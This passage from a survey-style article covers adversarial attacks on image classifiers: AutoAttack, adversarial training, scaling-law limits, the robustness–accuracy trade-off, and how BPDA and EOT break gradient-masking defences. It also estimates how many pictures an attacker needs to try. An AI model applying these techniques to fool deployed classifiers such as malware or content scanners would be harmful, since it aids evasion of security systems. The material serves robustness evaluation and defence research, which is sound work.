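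Gowal and colleagues repeated this with a million random linear classifiers of three classes. Ordinary PGD with two restarts fooled 96.16% of the classifiers that could be fooled, but only 92.39% of those for which a perturbation could produce just one wrong class. Targeting each class in turn fooled all of them. Ordinary PGD does worse when perturbations can produce fewer wrong classes, as is the case with a robust classifier. Gowal and colleagues also proved that the targeted method always finds the best attack on a linear classifier, but for deep networks they could construct cases that favour either method.

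The targeted method is usually stronger in tests on real networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared five untargeted restarts with nine targeted runs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons. For one CIFAR-10 defence, they reduced it from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better, so neither is safe to use alone.

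### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted an attack that gives reliable results without tuning. They first replaced PGD's fixed step size with one that adjusts automatically. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε to explore the allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then resumes from the best picture found so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

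They also changed the loss. The margin loss depends on the scale of the scores, so they divided the margin by the distance between the highest and the third-highest score:

DLR = −(F_y − max_{i≠y} F_i) / (F_highest − F_third)

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", where "logits" means the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the ratio nor the label. AutoAttack uses a targeted version with a slightly different denominator.

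The complete set combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two older attacks, one of which is FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). The last column below gives each attack's worst result across 49 published models, measured as how many percentage points higher a model's robust accuracy was under that attack than under the best single attack on the same model.

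| Attack | How it searches | Why it is included | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss of the true class | Widely used, and the best of the set on classifiers with random components | 89 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Makes one run towards each of nine wrong classes | The scale of the scores does not affect it | Under 12 |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a boundary | Has a different objective, and can work where gradients mislead PGD | 59 |
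| Square Attack | Tries random changes and looks only at the scores, for 5,000 queries | Needs no gradients | 70 |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public ranking of robust models, describes running the four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the previous ones failed to break. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Using several attacks helps because they can break different pictures. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB broke nothing and Square Attack left 20.44% of the pictures correctly classified, but all four together left 18.50%.

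AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. Croce and Hein still recommend it only as a minimum test. When a network doesn't obstruct gradient-based attacks, the extra attacks add little. For example, targeted DLR alone reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group to 44.28%, and the full set reduced it to 44.04%. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 44.03% with their own targeted method.

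Later work combines existing losses and attacks in new ways. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found no single loss reliable on every model. Switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss within one PGD run lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.05 percentage points on average, and switching between cross-entropy and DLR lowered it by 1.39. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose how to combine AutoAttack's components.

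### How a weak attack shows itself

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. An attack may miss perturbations that would succeed, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true value, and an evaluator has to check how well the attack searched.

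If the attack took too few steps, the loss is still rising when it stops, and doubling the number of steps lowers robust accuracy. The steps must also be large enough to use the whole budget. Ten steps of 0.5 can move a pixel value by at most 5, even if the budget is 8. But taking many steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps.

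Varying only the step size reveals a bad choice if the attack's result changes. If the step is too large, the attack keeps jumping across the allowed range and the loss swings up and down. If it is too small, the loss rises slowly and the attack may settle at a low local maximum near the start. Gowal and colleagues report that a common recipe, cross-entropy with a fixed step of about a tenth of the budget, was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested in a year. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 models.

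A saturated loss is harder to notice, because the attack appears to run normally. Suppose a network gives the cat picture scores of 400, 200 and 0 instead of 4, 2 and 0. The label is the same, but the probability of "dog" is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability of "cat" becomes exactly 1, and every entry in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero, so the attack leaves the picture unchanged.

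Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this fault. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. Auto-PGD reduced this only to 79.67% with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with targeted DLR. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no label, also made PGD with cross-entropy far more effective. A gradient that is mostly zeros is therefore a clear warning of the fault, as is a large difference in accuracy between loss functions. The same fault can weaken the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that the attack's success rate on a small CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 88.62% when it used probabilities or cross-entropy instead of raw scores.

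These checks still matter for new results because researchers still use the older attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Khan, Gehring and Paaßen tested their models with the sign method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the unconstrained models collapsed. All three attacks rely on gradients, so a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would be a useful check on that figure.

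### Robust networks can take fewer steps to fool

Fooling a robust classifier takes a larger perturbation, but not necessarily more computation. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) compared two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. It repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves towards the nearest decision boundary until the label changes.

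| Network | Median steps | Most steps | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | 15 | 0.209 |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 4 | 3.618 |

The adversarially trained network needed a perturbation about 17 times as large, but DeepFool found it in half as many steps. Rahmati and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a network's scores closer to linear and its decision boundaries flatter. The network then behaves more like the linear classifier above, for which a single step gives the exact answer.

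Saving two steps matters little to an attacker working on one picture, but it matters more to one who tries thousands of pictures in private before sending one. The result also comes from a single network design and an attack without a budget. When there is a budget and a picture's threshold is close to it, the search can again take a lot of computation, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network that needed 1,000 restarts.

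## Training a robust classifier and reading its score

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD during training and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly. It produced nearly all the classifiers with the highest published robust accuracies. The best one in the public ranking labels only about 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. That gives much less protection against an attacker who can try many pictures than against one who has a single picture to work with.

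### Minimising the worst loss

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training pictures as small as possible. In adversarial training, the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget takes the place of each picture's ordinary loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

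The defender trains the model to minimize the maximum loss an attacker can cause. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Mądry and colleagues with setting the CIFAR-10 benchmark at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

For a linear classifier, the maximum can be computed exactly, because the best attack lowers the gap between two classes by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every gap, so each weight reduces the gap in proportion to its size. Suppose a pixel value is typically 0.01 above its midpoint in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of trucks. Ordinary training will use this hint, since many such hints add up. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can reverse it, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero.

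A deep network has no exact answer, so the trainer approximates the maximum with PGD. For each batch of pictures, training goes through these steps:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to every picture.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD to raise the loss. A common recipe takes 10 steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed pictures, and change the weights slightly to lower the loss.
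4. Discard the perturbations and move on to the next batch.

The trainer cannot reuse old perturbations, because they were computed against weights that have since changed. Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, taken with respect to the weights, is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The justification is approximate because PGD finds a good perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. If the attack used in training is weak, the network may learn to resist only that attack.

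Repeating the attack greatly increases the computation needed for training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step with a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also says this added computation makes the method difficult to use on larger networks and datasets. Some versions need less computation, including one that RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models, lists under the title *Fast is better than free*. Its robust accuracy is 43.21%, close to the 44.04% of the network from Mądry's group.

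Many recent models use a variant called TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the untouched picture plus β times a penalty for how far a perturbation can shift the network's output. A larger β is supposed to increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, found that it doesn't always increase robustness. When they raised β from 2 to 6 on one network, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

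### Overfitting and synthetic pictures

Longer training on the same pictures doesn't keep improving robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained with 10-step PGD and tested with 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy on the test pictures jumped after epoch 100 (the 100th pass through the training set), when the trainer first reduced the size of the weight updates, then fell significantly as training went on. Researchers call this robust overfitting, because the network adapts to its training pictures in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

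One remedy is to train on more pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers generate more with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. RobustBench lists several models that share an architecture, the large network WideResNet-70-16, but were trained on different numbers of synthetic pictures.

| Synthetic training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
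|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The quality of the generated pictures seems to matter more than their quantity. Robust accuracy was 1.9 points higher with 100 million pictures than with 1 million, and another 4.6 points higher with 50 million from a better generator. These models come from several papers with different training recipes, though, so the pictures may not account for the whole difference.

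In a more controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues also found that synthetic pictures improve robustness. They trained the same network design repeatedly, changing only the proportion of synthetic pictures. Robust accuracy against 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% with real pictures alone, 73.56% with synthetic pictures alone, and 73.77% with the best mixture, nine synthetic pictures to one real. Clean accuracy rose as well, from 77.16% to 94.40%. Their network was a vision transformer, which overfits easily on small datasets, so other designs may gain less.

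Bartoldson and colleagues took this approach furthest, using 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train a single network. That network currently leads on CIFAR-10.

### The published scores

Croce and colleagues generally admit a classifier to the RobustBench ranking only if it has usable gradients, contains no random component and does not run an optimisation procedure for each input. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. For every model, Croce and colleagues record both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluator has found. The attacks are untargeted, according to the headings in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

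The table gives scores from April 2026 for the two CIFAR collections. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench*, Bunzel's (2026) survey of published robust models, and use half the perturbation budget. The last column, calculated from these scores, gives the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack turns into errors.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct pictures flipped |
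|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, highest-ranked model | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet, highest AutoAttack score | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

The leaders in this field change slowly. Bartoldson's network, published in 2024, still led the CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also places it first. The CIFAR-100 leader on RobustBench dates from 2023. CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 even without an attacker, because it has 100 classes and only 500 training pictures for each.

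The ImageNet score could be too high because it was measured only with AutoAttack. It belongs to MeanSparse, a method that modifies an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse network had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the method later reduced this to 73.10%.

A vision transformer may already have passed the CIFAR-10 leader. Wu and colleagues report 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. These are their own AutoAttack results, as their models were missing from the ranking in April 2026. If the results hold, the CIFAR-10 network makes fewer errors overall than Bartoldson's. But attacks cause it to misclassify 21.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 21.3% for Bartoldson's, so most of its advantage under attack comes from making fewer mistakes before any attack.

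### From a score to an attacker's chances

Bartoldson's network, which has the leading CIFAR-10 score, labels 9,368 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly before the attack and 7,371 after it. Of the 2,629 pictures it gets wrong after the attack, 632 were already mislabeled and the attack caused the other 1,997 errors.

An interceptor with one picture that the network would have labelled correctly therefore succeeds in 1,997 of 9,368 cases, or about 21%, at a budget of 8/255. Against an ordinary network he would succeed every time. So the premise that someone with the weights nearly always succeeds is wrong for this attacker at this budget, at least when he uses AutoAttack.

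An attacker who supplies the picture himself has much better odds, since he can try many in private. If each picture works with probability q, the chance that at least one of n works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.213, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 70% with five pictures, 91% with ten and 99% with twenty. On average, the attacker needs fewer than five pictures to find one that works. These figures are calculated from the published score, not measured in an experiment, and they count any wrong label as a success.

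They also assume that he draws the pictures independently and at random from something like the test set. Attacks on ten photographs of the same cat would tend to succeed or fail together, giving him less than a 91% chance. But he has no reason to choose at random. He can run many pictures through the network and start with the ones it labels with little confidence.

An attacker who needs one particular wrong label will have to try more pictures. Every picture that can be flipped can be moved into at least one of the nine wrong classes, so a targeted attack must succeed on at least 21.3% / 9, or 2.4%, of pictures when averaged over those classes. At that rate, an attacker has only a 21% chance of at least one success with ten pictures, and a 91% chance with about a hundred. Some targets will be much harder than this average, and for those the score gives no useful minimum.

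A hundred pictures is not many for an attacker to try, since two of AutoAttack's four attacks took less than half a minute on 50 pictures in a demonstration by Croce and colleagues. To keep an attacker who tries ten pictures below a 10% chance of succeeding on at least one, the attack would have to work on no more than about 1% of the pictures the network classifies correctly. It works on about 20% of them for Bartoldson's network.

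The same score means real protection for a system in which the attacker can alter only what other people send, but very little for one that accepts pictures from anybody and whose weights have leaked. Both judgements apply only within the tested perturbation budget, since the attacker succeeds more often with larger perturbations.

### How far more training could go

The rise from 44% to 74% suggests that larger networks and more pictures might eventually close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss, the simplest of which has the form

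L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. E is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited. Better pictures lower this remaining loss and also change B, which controls how much the network gains from additional ones. The loss here is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked pictures.

Formulas like this are called scaling laws. This one implied that the previous leader, which had 267 million weights, was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more pictures, scored about one point higher in robust accuracy.

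Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect synthetic pictures. They also put human performance near 90%, and estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. That is up to a billion times as much computation as their best network used.

An extrapolation across so many orders of magnitude deserves some scepticism. The researchers got similar answers from three versions of the law, which supports the fitting but doesn't test whether the same curve continues. They also studied only WideResNets, and the fitted constants could differ for another design. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that they do, since one of their vision transformers, with a third as many weights as WideResNet-70-16, reached 71.31% robust accuracy, slightly above the WideResNet's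 70.69%.

None of those results suggests a quick solution, however. Wu and colleagues raised their larger transformer's score from 72.17% to 74.97% by training it for five times as many epochs. A defender choosing a classifier today can reasonably expect small improvements from more computation, but should not plan on an improvement that makes the ten-picture attack impractical.

### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their label

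A limit near 90% could mean that the scaling law is wrong, or that some of the attacked pictures have no correct answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label each of the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified, and rate their confidence as high or low. The three then did the same with the untouched versions. The researchers also gave the attacked pictures to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

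People's accuracy dropped by an average of about 25% from the original pictures to the attacked ones. Assuming they would have labelled all of the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The human figure is close to the limit that the scaling law predicts for perfect training data.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures (about 7% of the test set) were invalid. In most of them, the original object had become unrecognisable. In 39%, the attack had made the picture look like something else, so most people made the same mistake as the network. For example, a picture from the class "horse" might now look like another animal to most viewers, and a classifier that still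 answered "horse" would be marked correct despite misidentifying what the picture now shows.

At 8/255, a change within the budget leaves the label intact for most pictures, as is usually assumed, but the assumption fails for enough of them that a perfect score is neither possible nor desirable. Without these invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

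The study had only three participants, all from the team that ran it. It also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

Removing the 727 invalid pictures still leaves the network vulnerable. Under the assumption most favourable to the network, that it first labelled all 727 correctly, the attack flips 1,270 of the remaining 8,641 correctly labelled pictures, or 14.7%. An attacker who tries ten random pictures still has about an 80% chance of finding one that works. This calculation is again for an untargeted attack.

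Whether invalid pictures should count depends on the use. They are useless to someone posting a banned image, but if nobody looks at the picture and the attacker only wants the label, the perturbed picture doesn't need to resemble the original.

### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Most inputs to most classifiers come from people who aren't attacking anything, and a robust classifier makes more mistakes on these inputs than an ordinary one does. Papers on robustness usually report the robust model's accuracy on these inputs, called clean accuracy, but not an ordinary model's. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 robust models from the public ranking. The table shows the average shortfall in percentage points, first against the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset and then against an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design.

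| Dataset and budget | Models | Behind the best | Behind a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Neither column isolates the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary classifiers may use better designs and far more training data, so comparing against them exaggerates the shortfall it causes. Comparing against ordinary classifiers of matching design is fairer, but about half of the matches use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 shortfall drops from 17.5 points to 14.0, while the others hardly change. Matching by design can also understate the shortfall, since some of the robust models learned from millions of synthetic pictures and the ordinary ones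 usually did not.

The averages include many old models. Among the ten most robust models in each setting, clean accuracy falls short of the best ordinary classifier by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack score and puts the MeanSparse network first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28%, which does not include the later correction to 73.10%. This has little effect on the estimated shortfall, because that network and Bartoldson's have almost the same clean accuracy.

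Losing a few points of clean accuracy can multiply the number of errors. The best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so it gets 50 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong. Bartoldson's network gets 632 wrong, more than twelve times as many.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If all errors are equally harmful and an ordinary classifier fails on every attacked picture, the robust network makes fewer errors than the best ordinary classifier only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the inputs. The threshold is about 1.5% when the comparison is with the ordinary network in the public ranking, which has a clean accuracy of 94.78%. Few systems see attacks that often, so a robust classifier is usually worthwhile only if a successful attack is far more harmful than an ordinary mistake, as it would be for a lock or a malware scanner.

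Combining networks can recover some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS, an entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, mixes the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate one. Its clean accuracy is 83.08%, almost eight points above the leader's 75.22%, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, less than one point below the leader's 42.66%. However, the defender has to run two networks.

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

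Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no amount of data or computation removes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In an example with convenient numbers, the two classes are +1 and −1. One input value equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 100 values each give weak evidence of the class, averaging 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

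A classifier that averages the 100 weak hints is right 99.9% of the time, because most of the noise cancels. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can shift every hint's average from 0.3 to −0.3, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack, since a change of 0.6 cannot reverse the sign of 1 or −1. Adversarial training would favour the second classifier, which is about five points less accurate on clean inputs.

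No classifier can do well on both untouched and attacked inputs here. To be right on 99% of untouched inputs, it has to follow the weak hints in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong value is wrong. Those cases look exactly like attacked inputs on which the strong value is right, so the classifier gets at least four-fifths of these attacked inputs wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, if the strong value is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ · p / (1 − p).

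Bunzel cites this work as showing that the trade-off is inherent. That claim is too strong for real photographs. The proof assumes that the attacker's budget is large enough to make the weak hints of one class indistinguishable from those of the other, and that the strong value is sometimes wrong. Whether these assumptions hold for photographs is an empirical question.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that standard image collections don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distances between images of different classes and found the classes well separated. On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of images from different classes was several times as far apart as the largest change an attacker is usually allowed to make.

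If every two pictures of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a robust and accurate classifier exists for those pictures. One such classifier returns the class of the nearest picture in the set. A perturbation of size ε leaves the attacked picture within ε of its original and more than ε from any picture of another class, so the answer stays the same.

This argument is limited because the imagined classifier uses the test pictures and their labels, whereas a real one has to learn from its training pictures. The training picture nearest to a new picture of a cat may well show a dog. The argument also holds only if every picture within the budget should keep its original label, and the human study found that some should not. Still, it suggests that most of the lost accuracy comes from how networks learn from the pictures rather than from the pictures themselves.

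*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already offered such an explanation. It showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, even when a classifier that is both exists. Suppose that each of an input's 3,072 values averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 4, and that the attacker has a budget of 0.5. A learner who sees a single example of the +1 class can use its values as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier will be right more than 99% of the time on new inputs, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel.

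Errors in the weights don't cancel under attack, because the attacker can change the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' sizes, and an error usually increases that sum whether it is positive or negative. The attack cuts accuracy to about 2%. If the learner averages ten examples, the errors shrink by a factor of about three, and robust accuracy rises above 99%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in problems of this type a single example can be enough for high clean accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, whatever the learning method. For 3,072 values the square root is about 55, although the exact multiple depends on the noise and the budget.

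Real photographs are much more complicated than this, but the CIFAR-10 results fit the explanation. Robust networks overfit the 50,000 training pictures and improve considerably when trained on millions more. For WideResNet-70-16, the additional pictures and better training recipes raised both robust accuracy, from 57.14% to 70.69%, and clean accuracy, from 85.29% to 93.25%. Much of the loss in clean accuracy in earlier robust networks was therefore avoidable.

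## Testing whether the measured robustness is real

Measured robust accuracy is too high when the attack used in the test misses adversarial examples that a better attack would find, and this is common. Khan and colleagues note that when Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, eight had robust accuracy more than 30 percentage points below the published figure.

A frequent cause of overstated robustness is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the perturbations that fool the classifier. Masking stops attacks that only follow the classifier's own gradient. But a white-box attacker has a copy of the classifier, and can delete a layer from it, replace a calculation or run it thousands of times while searching for an image that fools the original.

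### How masking misleads PGD

PGD works only if the gradient shows which way to move each pixel value. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe three ways a defence can spoil this information.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives it. Values of 106 and 107 both become 96, so the gradient at 106 is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But 114 becomes 128, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can change the network's input by 32 even though the gradient is zero.

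Stochastic gradients come from defences with a random component, such as resizing the picture by a random amount. Each run of the classifier gives a different gradient, so a step that raises the loss on one run may lower it on the next. Suppose a pixel's true gradient entry is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single run gives the right sign only 63% of the time. Against the linear classifier described earlier, whose weights all have the same size, a step with 63% of the signs right lowers the gap between "cat" and "truck" by only about a quarter of the possible amount.

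Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds the output of one calculation into the next many times. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by some factor at every repetition. A factor of 0.9 repeated 100 times shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it nearly 14,000 times. Rounding errors can then exceed the useful part of the gradient, making even its signs unreliable.

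### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is an early example of masking. The defender trains a "teacher" network, dividing its scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The teacher's probabilities then replace the original labels on the training pictures, so a picture might be labeled 80% a 7 and 20% a 1. A second network is trained on these new labels at the same temperature. After training, the defender sets T back to 1 and uses this second network as the classifier.

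The paper that introduced defensive distillation reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the reason was the size of the scores. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, scores this large saturate the loss, and the gradient vanishes.

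The main repair was to divide the scores by T again before computing the gradient. The original attack, which alters a few pixels completely, had made the distilled network assign the attacker's chosen class to 0.45% of the digits. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4%, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed more pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

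The later attacks by Carlini and Wagner, including the one with the margin loss, succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradient, by computing perturbations that fooled an ordinary network with high confidence and transferred to the distilled one.

### Two tools against masked gradients

Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, within the limits set in each defence's paper.

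For shattered gradients they used backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the complete defence forwards to see what it does to the picture. When he calculates the gradient backwards, he replaces the unusable step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a preprocessing step g only cleans the picture, so that g(x) ≈ x, he can act as if it did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

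In the rounding example, this gradient shows whether the network's loss would rise if the pixel were brighter. The attacker raises the pixel from 106 towards 114, until it rounds to a higher value. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps than usual. The replacement belongs only in the backward calculation, because using it in the forward calculation too made some attacks many times weaker and others useless.

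One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold, so ordinary gradients don't exist. The defenders designed a white-box attack for this encoding, trained the network against it, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Perturbations transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, which showed that the white-box attack had missed perturbations that fool the network. An attack that replaced each jump with a ramp in the backward calculation lowered accuracy to 30%.

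The second tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which deals with randomness by averaging:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ the mean gradient over k random draws of t

In the example with a true entry of 1 and noise of 3, averaging ten draws gives the right sign about 85% of the time, and averaging 100 does so more than 99.9% of the time.

Another of the nine defences resized each ImageNet picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 pixels. There are 12,528 ways to do this, and the defenders called an attack that considers a larger number of them "computationally impossible". But an attacker can average the gradient over a sample of them instead of trying them all. EOT, which does this, lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong in ten out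 of ten trials.

The table gives the five results that have a clear figure before and after.

| Defence | Change to the attack | Accuracy reported | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture from clean patches | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
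| PixelDefend, which moves the picture towards more probable ones | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Differentiating through the search for the closest digit is impractical, so the attackers looked for adversarial digits among those the generative network can produce, which a perfect search would leave unchanged. They found such digits, but the defence's search is imperfect and altered them. An attack with BPDA then succeeded on 45% of the digits.

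The two remaining defences used adversarial training, and the robustness claimed for them held up. The method from Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy at the usual budget, compared with 30% for thermometer encoding, so adversarial training does better without the encoding. The network with the encoding had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, and it learned to resist only that attack.

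### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

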